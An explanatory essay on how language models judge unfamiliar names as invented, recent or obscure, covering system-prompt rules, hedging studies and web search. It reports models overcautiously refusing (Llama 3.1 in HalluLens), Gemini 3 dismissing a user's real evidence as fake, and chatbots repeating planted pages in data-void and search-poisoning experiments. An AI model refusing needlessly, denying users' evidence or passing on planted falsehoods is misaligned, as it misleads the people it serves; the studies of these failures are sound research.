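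A stated date is often the most useful clue for telling recent names from the rest. A date well before the model's training cutoff nearly rules out a recent event, while a date after the cutoff means the event is either recent or invented.

However, the date may belong to something else, such as a politician's birth. Dates shortly before the cutoff are also hard to interpret because the training text has little about those months. The date may even be invented, as in a question about a made-up coup.

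The model also needs an accurate estimate of its own training cutoff, and many models place theirs too early. Such a model may label an unfamiliar, invented event as too recent, even though its training data cover the period when the event supposedly happened.

Today's date matters because the share of questions about recent things grows as a model ages. Suppose the prior for a recent coup is 0.01 soon after the cutoff and 0.20 two years later, while the prior for an invented one stays at 0.05. The probability that a coup mentioned without a date is invented then falls from 0.82 to 0.20.

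A model that isn't given today's date may respond as if no time has passed since its training. A correct date doesn't always help, though. Gemini 3 treated one as a sign that it was reading fiction. The time since the training cutoff also matters much less for some subjects than for others. Two years after the cutoff, for example, an unfamiliar medieval monk is still much more likely to be obscure than recent.

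If an unknown name has the next number in a product series, that is good evidence that the product is recent. If a model knows the fourth version of a popular product and a user asks about the fifth, the fifth has probably come out since the model's training cutoff. By this reasoning, Gemini 3 should have taken GPT-5 for a recent model rather than a fictional one.

But some series have gaps. Microsoft went from Windows 8.1 to Windows 10, so "Windows 9" fits the series but was never released. Wimbledon was cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic. A number that seems too high can also be real, as when Apple followed iOS 18 with iOS 26 in 2025. Testers and people who start rumours can easily make up a name by using the next number, so a name that fits the series doesn't prove that the product exists.

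### The field and the name

The chance that a model doesn't know a real name from before its cutoff depends largely on how thoroughly its training text covers the field. Coverage of heads of state, chemical elements and items in popular games has few gaps. For example, a model that knows the leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor in *Minecraft* would almost certainly know a copper version from before its cutoff. If it doesn't, the copper armor is probably either recent or invented, and recent is a reasonable guess because *Minecraft* often gets new items.

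Coverage can vary a lot within a field. A model may know every government a country has had but hardly any of its mayors, so "politics" is too broad a category for estimating u. Even a complete list can become outdated. A model trained in 2010 could have known every country and still been wrong, in 2012, to deny that South Sudan was one.

The form of a name is one of the few clues that can separate invented names from recent ones. "Eprurg" doesn't look like the name of a country in any familiar language, and few people would combine the words in "vibrator third palatalization". But many real names also look made up. One gene is called *sonic hedgehog*, and companies often invent words for new products. A model may also mistake a real name for an invented one if the name comes from a language that was rare in its training data.

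A normal-looking name is even weaker evidence that something exists, since testers often build names from pieces of real ones and chatbots that make up a person or a book tend to choose a plausible name. A name's form is therefore most useful for spotting careless inventions, and a model that relies on it will be too suspicious of unusual real names.

### The question and the person asking

Details in the prompt can connect an unknown name to things the model has learned about. If a user says a bookshop is on a particular street in Hong Kong, the model can check whether the street exists and whether the rest of the description fits. A user who has dealt with a real shop can often supply such details easily, while someone testing the model with an invented name may give none.

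But details are easy to make up, and a language model can write a page of them in seconds. The fake papers about bixonimania had plenty of them. A wrong detail doesn't prove that the name is invented, because users misremember streets and dates. Details could also make it harder for a model to notice that it doesn't know the name, much as unhelpful facts slowed down the people in Glucksberg and McCloskey's experiment.

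Where the user probably found the name changes how likely each cause is. A name from this morning's news is probably recent, while one from a family letter is probably obscure or private. A reference supplied by another chatbot is much more likely to be invented. Users don't always mention their source, but the question may suggest it. Someone who asks when a shop closes on Sundays has probably seen the shop or heard of it, while someone who asks "Is there anything called X?" may already doubt that X exists.

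Even a good source can be wrong. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder President Bush online in December 2012, nearly six years before his death. It's also risky to assume that users ask about invented people as often as testers do. In a test where half of the unfamiliar councillors are invented, the illustrative calculation gives a probability of 0.51 that a particular councillor is invented. A model that assumed the same proportion among ordinary users' questions, where the correct probability was 0.05, would doubt far too many real people.

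### Estimating one's own coverage

u is the hardest number to estimate, because the model has to judge how much it would have learned about something it doesn't know. Small errors in u can matter a great deal. With u at 0.001, the dated coup was almost certainly invented. If the true value were 0.05, the probability that it was invented would be only 0.51, and a model that denied every such coup would be wrong about half the time.

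A value of 0.05 is plausible for some coups. The attempt may have failed within hours, in a country that the training text barely covers. The user may also call it by a different name. A model trained on thousands of pages about Portugal's Carnation Revolution could still fail to connect them with a rarer name for the same coup.

A model could check its coverage by trying to recall other coups from the same region and decade. If it can't recall any, its ignorance of this one means little. Recalling some is less informative, because the coups that come to mind are those the training text covered best. An outside test of the model on a random sample of real coups would give a better estimate of u.

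People don't seem to rely on a simple count of what they remember either. In Gentner and Collins's second experiment, the character in each scenario remembered two or five similar things, such as animals at a zoo. Failing to remember something else, such as an elephant, lowered the average likelihood rating by 1.32 points when the character remembered two things and by only 0.63 when the character remembered five. If people judged knowledge by the count, the failure should have mattered more with five. Gentner and Collins suggest that the longer list may have drawn attention to how much the character had seen rather than how much they knew, so the experiment may not have tested the idea well.

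Mazor describes cases where people misjudge their own abilities. A backwards N among ordinary Ns stands out immediately, but when there isn't one, people check the letters one by one before saying so, apparently because they don't know that they would have noticed it. A model that underestimates its coverage in this way would overestimate the chance that an invented coup was real.

Beliefs about memory can also change what people deny having seen. In experiments that Mazor cites, Strack and colleagues led some participants to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones. These participants were then more likely to say that a common word had not been on a list they had studied. Participants who believed the opposite were more likely to reject rare words. If models are similar, training could make them deny more names without making them better at judging which ones they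 would have known.

### When a familiar name has an unfamiliar bearer

If a person shares a name with someone famous, a language model may not detect that it has no information about that person. Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan, a dentist in Leeds, opened a practice. The name is extremely familiar, so the model lacks the clue that an unfamiliar name would provide.

A model can choose the wrong meaning of a name even when it knows both. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, in *To Know or Not To Know?*, using 49 names that refer both to a company and to something else, such as a fruit or a person. After confirming that every model could describe both meanings, they asked questions that fit only one, such as when Apple was founded, and checked whether the model had chosen the right one.

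| Question | Meaning the model prefers | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the name ("Apple") | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Also gives the type ("company Apple") | 99.0% | 85.1% |

Models tended to choose the meaning with more Wikipedia page views. When the researchers asked Mixtral for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", it replied that Boeing was a corporation and not a person, although it had earlier described the person. A famous company can therefore lead a model to deny that a real person with the same name exists. These models are now old, and the study doesn't cover cases where the model has no information about the second bearer of the name. Those are probably harder, since the model has no other meaning to choose.

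When a name belongs to someone famous but the user may mean someone else, the best clue is a mismatch between the question and the famous person. A model should check whether it has information about a dentist in Leeds called Michael Jordan, not just whether it recognises the name. It would fail to recognise nearly all real dentists in Leeds, so failing to recognise this one is no reason to think that the user made him up. A mismatch can also be the user's mistake. Someone who asks about Andrej Karpathy's novels may well mean the AI researcher and be wrong about the novels.

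Recent names can be shared too, because companies often give new products ordinary words as names. Meta launched an app called Threads in July 2023. If a user asks an older model how to delete their threads, the model may give advice about email or sewing, and the name would give no clue that the question is about something new.

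## What should a model say in each case?

A model should say what it can justify, which isn't always the same as what is true. No model has a complete list of Hong Kong's bookshops, so a model that told a user that Storyhouse, the made-up bookshop, doesn't exist would be right only by luck. It could justify saying that it doesn't know the shop. Denying that something exists makes sense only when the clues in the question make it very likely that someone invented the name.

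### A reply for each cause

The replies in this table assume a model that can't search the web and whose training data end in early 2025.

| What the clues suggest | Question | Good reply | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | When was Harold Whitcombe, the US president between Pierce and Buchanan, born? | "Buchanan took office directly after Pierce in 1857, so nobody served between them. Do you mean Millard Fillmore, who came before Pierce?" | Giving a date of birth |
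| Recent | How many armor points does copper horse armor give in *Minecraft*? | "I don't know that item. My training data end in early 2025, so it may be newer than that. The game's wiki should have the number." | Giving a number that would fit the other kinds of horse armor, or denying that the item exists |
| Obscure | What do students think of icourse.club? | "I don't have reliable information about that site. If you paste in some of its reviews, I can summarise them." | Guessing from the site's name |
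| Unclear | Is Storyhouse in Hong Kong good for novels? | "I don't know a bookshop called Storyhouse there. It could be small or new, or the name could be slightly different. Do you have a link or an address?" | Praising its collection |

If a question has a false premise, the reply should correct it first and give a reason the user can check, such as the order of the presidents. "I couldn't find any record of that person" is a worse reason, because a model without a search tool hasn't looked for records.

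The model can also suggest the name the user probably meant. Someone who asks about *20 Angry Men* most likely wants *12 Angry Men*, and someone who types "Michael Joordan" wants an answer about Michael Jordan. But the model should only suggest things it can recall facts about. Qwen 3 8B's reply cast doubt on a "Delta Air train crash" but then described a supposed derailment in Atlanta, which didn't help the user.

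A model that has read about the bixonimania hoax can explain that the disease doesn't exist and that a researcher made it up to test AI systems. It can then ask about the user's symptoms, since someone who asks about a disease may well be ill.

If a name is too recent, the model should mention its knowledge cutoff, so that the user understands why it has no information and knows to look for newer sources. The model should take the cutoff date from its instructions if they include one, because many models place their own cutoff too early. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a since-replaced version of the company's public guidelines, lists the knowledge cutoff among the facts a model can usually share with users.

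A model can still help with news that it can't confirm. If a user says that a prime minister resigned yesterday and asks who takes over, the model can explain how that country replaces a prime minister and say that it has only the user's word for the resignation. If the user asks who the prime minister is, the model can name the most recent one it knows of and give the date of that information. But if the user says that something the model doesn't recognize dates from the 1990s, the model shouldn't mention its training cutoff, because doing so would send the user to the wrong sources.

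When a name is obscure, the model should say that it lacks information, without calling the thing itself little known. That description would have been wrong for tuixue.online, a popular site.

Asking for context helps only if the model needs it. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the newer prompt to tell the model to ask first only when it can't answer without the missing information. The model should therefore ask for context if a user wants to know a shop's opening hours, but if the user wants a letter that mentions the shop translated, it should simply translate the letter.

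If a model can't tell why it doesn't recognize a name, it should admit ignorance and mention the explanations that are still likely. A model asked about an unfamiliar national coup, with no date given, could reply, "I don't know of this coup. It may have happened after my training data ended, or the report may be wrong." It needn't mention that the coup might be obscure, because that is very unlikely.

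### Choosing a reply by its expected cost

A simple calculation shows when a denial is worth the risk. Suppose that denying something real costs 10, describing something invented as real also costs 10, and reserving judgement always costs 1, because the user has to look elsewhere. If p is the probability that the name is invented, the expected costs are

deny = 10(1 − p)

describe as real = 10p

reserve judgement = 1

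| Name | p | Deny | Describe as real | Reserve judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village councillor | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| National coup, no date | 0.33 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| National coup, dated before the cutoff | 0.98 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 1 |

With these penalties, the model should deny that the thing exists when p is above 0.9, treat it as real when p is below 0.1, and reserve judgement in between.

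The calculation understates the harm of describing the thing as real if the description includes any details, because it assumes that those details are correct whenever the thing exists. A model that doesn't recognise the name would mostly be guessing, and its guesses would usually be wrong even when the thing is real. The 0.5 for the councillor therefore applies only if the model takes the person's existence for granted without describing them, as in "I don't have any information about this councillor, but the village council's website may list its members."

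Whether the model should deny the dated coup depends on how well it can estimate its own coverage. If 5% of the coups that users ask about are invented, p is above 0.9 only if the model would fail to recognise fewer than about one in 170 real coups. If it would fail to recognise one in 20, a denial has an expected penalty of 4.9, so the model should reserve judgement. A developer who tuned a model on a test where half the coups are invented could easily make it deny too often, because denial would be the best reply on that test even if the model failed to recognise one real coup in ten.

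The penalties are illustrative, and changing them can change the best reply. Reserving judgement deserves a higher penalty when the user has to decide soon and can't look anything up. If that penalty were 4, the best option for the coup with no date would be to treat it as real, which has a penalty of 3.3. Describing an invented medicine could deserve a penalty far above 10 if the user then took something because of the description.

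A wrong denial also does less harm when worded as "I don't know of any such coup, and I would expect to" than as "That didn't happen", because the user can see what the denial is based on. If the milder wording reduced that harm from 10 to 4, it would be worth using whenever p was above 0.75.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps on web pages. The earliest are dated 12 July 2024, according to Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). The company translates the pages' titles but leaves the prompts in English.

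The prompt of 22 November 2024 in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5* (2024) required Claude to end replies about very obscure people, objects or topics with a reminder that it might hallucinate. A subject counted as very obscure if the requested information was unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet. The version in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* required this reminder only if the reply contained a lot of precise information about the obscure subject.

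These rules allowed Claude to write an invented biography as long as a warning followed it. The user would still have had to work out which details were wrong. The rules also relied on the model detecting that a subject was obscure, which is harder when an obscure person shares a name with a famous one.

The prompt of 1 September 2026 in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is stricter. Under it, Claude should say when it can't verify a name, figure, web address or other fact it states, and should say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. This would rule out most invented biographies. But the prompt has no separate rule for names that don't refer to anything real, so it doesn't specify when Claude should correct a user who asks about one. The 9 November prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a similar section on the knowledge cutoff but lacks these two instructions.

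The rules for recent events have changed less. The November 2024 prompt barred Claude from ever suggesting that events after its cutoff were rumours or inaccurate. Claude could discuss such events and ask about them, but not confirm or deny that they had happened. ChatGPT's reply about the capture of Nicolás Maduro would have broken the first of these rules, because it suggested misinformation as an explanation.

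The 2026 prompts also tell Claude not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff if it can't search to verify them, and to mention the cutoff only when relevant. This is a sensible default, but it shouldn't stop a model from using general knowledge to reject a claim that would be implausible at any date.

Developers also add individual facts to a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a notice about two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge cutoff is the end of May, so the notice explains that it is Claude's only source for these events. It tells Claude to confirm them if asked and adds that "it doesn't deny the suspension happened". The notice was in the prompt by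 9 August, when Willison (2026) quoted it.

Under the general rule alone, Claude would neither confirm nor deny the suspension. With the notice, it can give the dates, link to the company's statement and warn that things may have changed since. But this works only for events that somebody at Anthropic thought to include.

The earlier prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that without this statement the model would have denied it, because its training had ended too early and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, which had a later cutoff.

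OpenAI's rules on uncertainty are less specific to unknown names. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the company's guidelines on 29 October 2026 and organised them around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Applied to an unknown name, this rules out both inventing facts and giving a denial that sounds more certain than the model is. It doesn't settle how likely it must be that the name is made up before the model should correct the user.

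Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the later changes, says that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An unfamiliar name that could be either recent or invented is one such case.

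### What the published rules leave out

Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with search turned on, use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, through which other companies build Claude into their products. A model that follows the published rules in Anthropic's app may therefore behave differently elsewhere.

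The published prompt also leaves out instructions for particular features. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule that wasn't in it. The model replied that separate blocks covered memory, web search, citations and other features. This is the model's own account, but it fits Anthropic's description. Search and citation rules could matter a great deal for unknown names, since they may specify when a model should look one up.

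A published rule also doesn't show how well a model follows it. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The model also hallucinated slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. OpenAI acknowledges that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

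### Is it better to hedge or to correct?

A model that hedges about everything is of little use, as Llama 3.1 8B's many refusals in HalluLens showed. But a model that confidently corrects users will sometimes tell people that their employer, their home town's festival or that morning's news doesn't exist, which is insulting as well as wrong because they know it does.

Hedges are informative only if a model uses them selectively. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. If it hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check. If it hedges 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, a hedged answer is wrong 60% of the time and an unhedged one about 7%. Users then have a good reason to check the hedged answers and can usually rely on the others.

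Experiments suggest that people pay attention to such wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the system less and answered more accurately. They seem to have accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

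A long explanation can weaken a hedge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations to match the model's own confidence helped people judge which answers to trust.

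Both studies tested answers to ordinary questions, so they don't show how people react when a model doesn't recognise a name. They do suggest that "I don't know this shop" may work better than "It is unclear whether this shop exists". They also give a reason to stop there, because three paragraphs about what the shop might sell could persuade the user that the model knows it. In its 2026 prompts, Anthropic likewise asks for brief caveats and for most of the reply to go to the main answer.

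For unknown names, the objection to hedging is weaker than it first seems, because a sentence about what the model doesn't know takes little time to read and the rest of the reply can still help with the task. The objection to correction is stronger, because some of the people most certain that a name is real know the person who has it. But some corrections are still useful. A user who believes that someone served as US president between Pierce and Buchanan is better off being told that no one did than reading "I'm not familiar with that president".

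A correction is easier to accept if it sticks to the facts. Telling users that they have probably confused two events, or fallen for misinformation, adds a claim about them that the model usually can't support. If the user then supplies a source, the model should consider it and be ready to change its answer. Gemini 3 instead dismissed Andrej Karpathy's evidence about the date as fake.

### Private people

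Little or nothing is public about most people. If a user wants help with a letter to a landlord called Maria Lindqvist, the model has no reason to question that she exists and can write the letter from what the user says. If the user asks what she is like, the model should say that it has no information about her.

Describing the wrong person can do much more harm than describing the wrong shop. If another Maria Lindqvist has a conviction for fraud, a model that mentions it could ruin the landlord's reputation. Suppose such a mistake counts as a loss of 1,000 on the same scale as before. Mentioning the conviction would then be better than reserving judgement only if the model were more than 99.9% sure that the landlord was the person convicted. Even a matching name and city rarely justify that much certainty.

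The nearest rule in Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 is that Claude should not use a name the user hasn't given, even one it could infer from an email address or a username. The reason given in the prompt is that supplying a name is a claim about who someone is, and Claude can't verify it. An address that starts with "mlindqvist", for example, could belong to Maria or Magnus, or be a shared family account. The prompt also has a rule against making claims about any individual's mental state or motivation.

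The model also needs to take more care when asking for context. An address helps to identify a bookshop, but a private person's address, workplace or age could help someone track them down. The model can usually ask what the user is trying to do instead. People with a public role are a partial exception, since it is legitimate to ask how a village councillor voted, even if it isn't legitimate to ask for the councillor's home address.

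A model should sometimes withhold a private detail it has learned, such as a home address from an old web page, but saying "I don't know" would be false. For confidential instructions, OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* tells the model to refuse rather than lie, without revealing whether the information exists. Applied to private people, this means giving the same refusal whether or not the model has learned the address. If it refused only when it had one, the refusal would reveal that it did. Mowshowitz reports that the current version of the *Model Spec* puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information in its highest-level rules.

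Users also ask models about their own names. A user who gets a stranger's career may find it funny, but an employer who asks about the same name may believe it. The model can say that it has no reliable information about anyone of that name who fits the description, and that this is normal for people who aren't public figures.

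## How does web search change the problem?

A model that can search the web can answer questions about things its training text never covered. This helps most with recent names. For example, the *Minecraft* wiki now lists the number of armor points that a model trained in early 2025 lacks. Search also finds some obscure names, but it should find nothing for an invented one.

Web search helps only if the model decides to search, writes a query that finds the right thing, checks that the results concern what the user meant, and draws the right conclusion if there are no results.

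### Deciding to search

CJR attributes ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture to inconsistency in when it searches, since it answered correctly two days later. Live searches use computing power and slow down the reply, so chatbots use automated routing to determine from the prompt and its context whether a search is worthwhile. The companies don't disclose how this routing works, and it may skip a search when what the model learned in training isn't enough.

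*Wired* called the false answers expected behaviour, but CJR calls them a product defect because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask" and users can't see the signals behind that choice. Repeating one question can show that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches, but not what caused it to choose wrongly.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested the decision to search on a larger scale. They asked commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about common knowledge and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. But they searched less often when a news question contained no hint of time, such as a year or the word "recent".

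| Model | Searched, with a time hint | Searched, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

The question "How many armor points does copper horse armor give?" doesn't indicate that the item is new, and the player who asks may not know that it is.

Mistral Small didn't search on 152 news questions, and it abstained on 90 of these even though a search could have supplied the answer. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. It was told to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know. A programming error kept those instructions from GPT-5 mini, so the two models' search rates aren't strictly comparable.

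The hardest case is a new fact about a familiar name, such as who governs Venezuela, because a model may be confident in an outdated answer and never search. The decision to search should therefore depend on whether the answer could have changed since the training cutoff, as well as on whether the name is familiar.

### Searching only when a name is unfamiliar

Searching for everything takes time and costs money, and irrelevant results can make an answer worse. Some researchers have therefore tried to trigger a search only when the model probably lacks the facts.

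*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts how often the names in a question appear in four trillion tokens of training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia before the model answers. It also checks each sentence the model writes. If the sentence links two things that never appear near each other in the training text, the system searches again and the model rewrites the sentence. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts.

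| When the system searches | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20.1% | 0 |
| Once for every question | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| When the names are rare | 27.6% | 0.76 |
| When the names are rare or a sentence lacks support | 32.7% | 2.61 |

Counting names saved about a quarter of the searches and still gave better answers than searching every time. Checking the sentences improved accuracy further but more than tripled the number of searches.

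The system may treat "NYC" and "New York City" as different places, count them separately, and search unnecessarily. It may also skip a search it needs, because it averages the counts. If a question mentions a village that appears 10 times and a country that appears a million times, the average is about 500,000, far above the threshold.

Min and colleagues also warn that a fixed collection of text has no meaningful counts for things that appeared later. A new word would still trigger a search because its count is zero. The greater risk is a new thing with an old name, such as Meta's Threads app, or a new fact about someone famous.

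How many searches such a method saves depends heavily on the questions. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia page views to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should search, which it did for 15% of the questions in TriviaQA but 92% in Natural Questions. The model correctly answered 63.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, compared with 63.6% when it never searched, and 49.8% of those in Natural Questions, compared with 49.6% when it always searched. Perfect decisions about when to search would have raised these scores to 73.6% and 60.8%. Page views seem to have been a good guide to whether searching suited each set of questions as a whole, but not to which individual questions needed it.

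The model's own activations can also guide the decision to search. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. Depending on the prediction, they started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. On separate search tasks, it cut calls by up to 56% with no loss of accuracy. Telling models to use tools sparingly worked less well, because they also skipped calls they needed. Two thirds of the tasks in the main test involved calculation or following a procedure, so the 38% is weak evidence about unfamiliar names.

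The familiarity probe in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* could serve the same purpose, but Brzezinka didn't measure how many searches it would save. For Bielik 11B, the probe was much worse at predicting wrong answers about real names (AUROC 0.76) than at separating real names from invented ones. Without search, the model was wrong about 84% of the real names in this test, so searching for all of them would have wasted few searches.

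### Finding the right thing

A query has to include whatever distinguishes the thing the user means from others with the same name. Searching for "Michael Jordan" will find the basketball player, but it is unlikely to find a dentist in Leeds with that name unless the query mentions dentistry or Leeds.

Copying the user's wording can also limit what a search finds. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2018 scandal in the Catholic Church, for which searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned separate groups of pages. A model that tries only one wording could miss most of what people have written about an event.

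Even a good query can return pages about a namesake, so the model should check that another detail, such as the person's job or town, also matches. If nothing in the question identifies the person, the model should ask the user who they mean. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *HopRefusalBench* that models with search rarely do this.

Each of the 889 questions in their test takes two to five steps to answer, and one of those steps can't be completed. That step may contain a false premise, require something nobody knows, or lack a detail needed to identify what the question is about. Ten models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A reply counted as correct if it identified the actual problem and either declined to answer, asked for clarification or qualified its answer. The table shows five of the models.

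| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The best result with search was 42.9%, and nine of the ten models did worse with search than without it. Depending on the model, search overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of the correct replies and fixed only 4.2% to 16.9% of the rest. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, got 34.4% correct without search. With search, it lost 67.3% of those correct replies, or about 23 percentage points, and fixed 7.5% of the rest, or about 5 points, which left it at 16.2%.

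Questions with a missing detail were the hardest. With search, models handled 1.2% to 11.6% of them correctly, compared with 17.1% to 59.0% of those with a false premise. The models tended to choose a plausible person or thing and answer about that.

Models did better when the faulty step came last. Qwen3.5-397B handled 55.4% of those questions correctly, but only about 30% of those with an earlier faulty step. Xie and colleagues suggest that a faulty step is harder to detect when plausible steps follow it. If a user asks which prize the founder of Storyhouse won, the model may look for the prize without checking whether the shop exists.

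Search didn't always lead to more invented answers. The six models that ran out of searches on at least a third of the questions all gave fewer unsupported answers with search than without it. The researchers counted these unfinished attempts as failures instead of asking for a final reply, as a commercial product might. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the products people use may behave differently.

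### What an empty result means

Bayes' rule applies to an empty search result much as it does to an unrecognised name. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the name is invented, and v the chance that a search finds nothing about a real thing of this kind. If searches for invented names always come back empty, then after an empty result

P(invented) = p / (p + (1 − p)v)

The values of p in this table come from the earlier examples, and those of v are illustrative.

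| Name | p | v | Invented, after an empty result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National coup, no date | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| National coup, said to have begun minutes ago | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Village councillor | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Village councillor, poorly indexed language | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the search, the undated coup was more likely to be recent than invented. An empty result practically rules out a real coup, because news sites around the world would have covered it. The councillor is still very probably real after an empty result, since a village may publish its councillors' names only in meeting minutes or on a noticeboard.

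An empty search result means very little in the first minutes of breaking news, and the model should say that it can't confirm the report yet. An empty result also means almost nothing if the search engine indexes few pages in the relevant language. Searching again in the local language and script may help, particularly if the model translated or transliterated the name.

Indexing can take much longer than a few minutes for ordinary websites. When Guerra and colleagues published test pages, Google took up to 48 hours to index those on established sites and those they had submitted to it. They left another 15 pages on new sites for search engines to discover. After 25 days, none had appeared in any of 135 chatbot replies to questions about their topics. A small new shop's website could be just as hard to find.

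The value of v should also reflect that the model didn't recognise the name. A real coup absent from its training text probably received little coverage, so a search is more likely to miss it too. For a coup dated before the cutoff, an empty result is therefore weaker evidence that it never happened than it seems.

Some search results that look empty are technical failures. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained 79 times after an apparent search, and 31 of its explanations mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect that the results never reached the model's final answer. A model should conclude that a search found nothing only if it can tell that the search ran.

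### Invented names with web pages

Finding a page doesn't prove that a name is real. Bixonimania, a made-up eye condition, started with two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. *Nature* reported that by that April Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Osmanovic Thunström had expected the few mentions to have no effect, and told Scientific American that a later citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots treat the condition as more real.

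Osmanovic Thunström mainly describes the experiment as a demonstration of how training data gets into models. But developers had little time to train new models between the first posts and the April answers, so at least some of the chatbots probably found the pages through live search.

A model that doesn't recognise a disease and finds only a handful of pages about it can reasonably call it "relatively rare". Real rare diseases look like this too, as do village festivals and minor poets. Before anybody wrote about the invented disease bixonimania, an empty search result would have been a reason to doubt it. Once a few pages mentioned it, the search was no longer empty, and the disease looked obscure rather than nonexistent.

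Some invented names get into search indexes without anyone planting them. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) cites a finding that Google Scholar creates records for cited documents that don't exist. If a chatbot makes up a paper and someone copies the reference into a bibliography, a later search for the title may find a record of it.

Guerra and colleagues measured how easily a single page can influence an answer. They chose 56 topics with little or no reliable coverage, including newly coined terms such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and published one misleading page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these topics. The page appeared in 31% of the 504 replies, either in the answer or in its list of sources. The rate was 56% for pages on established sites and 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google.

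Of the 149 replies that used or cited a page, 73% gave no warning about it. When the user sounded sceptical, 41% of these replies included a warning, compared with 16% when the question was neutral. Pages tied to breaking news were the most likely to appear, so a hoax is easiest to spread while news is breaking, which is also when an empty search result is the weakest evidence that a name doesn't exist.

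Whether a model accepts an invented name as real also depends on how well it knows the field. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved search results for 225 products and services and replaced a real brand in the results with an invented one. When they changed the top three pages, 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. When they changed only the top page, the range was 2% to 27%.

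With three changed pages, the models recommended invented brands in 82% of cases for dining but only 23% for phones and computers. An unfamiliar phone brand should stand out to a model, but an unfamiliar restaurant is little reason for doubt.

Turning on reasoning in two models made them recommend invented brands more often, by 18 and 9 percentage points. Instructions to be sceptical also raised the rate, by an average of 24 points among the closed commercial models.

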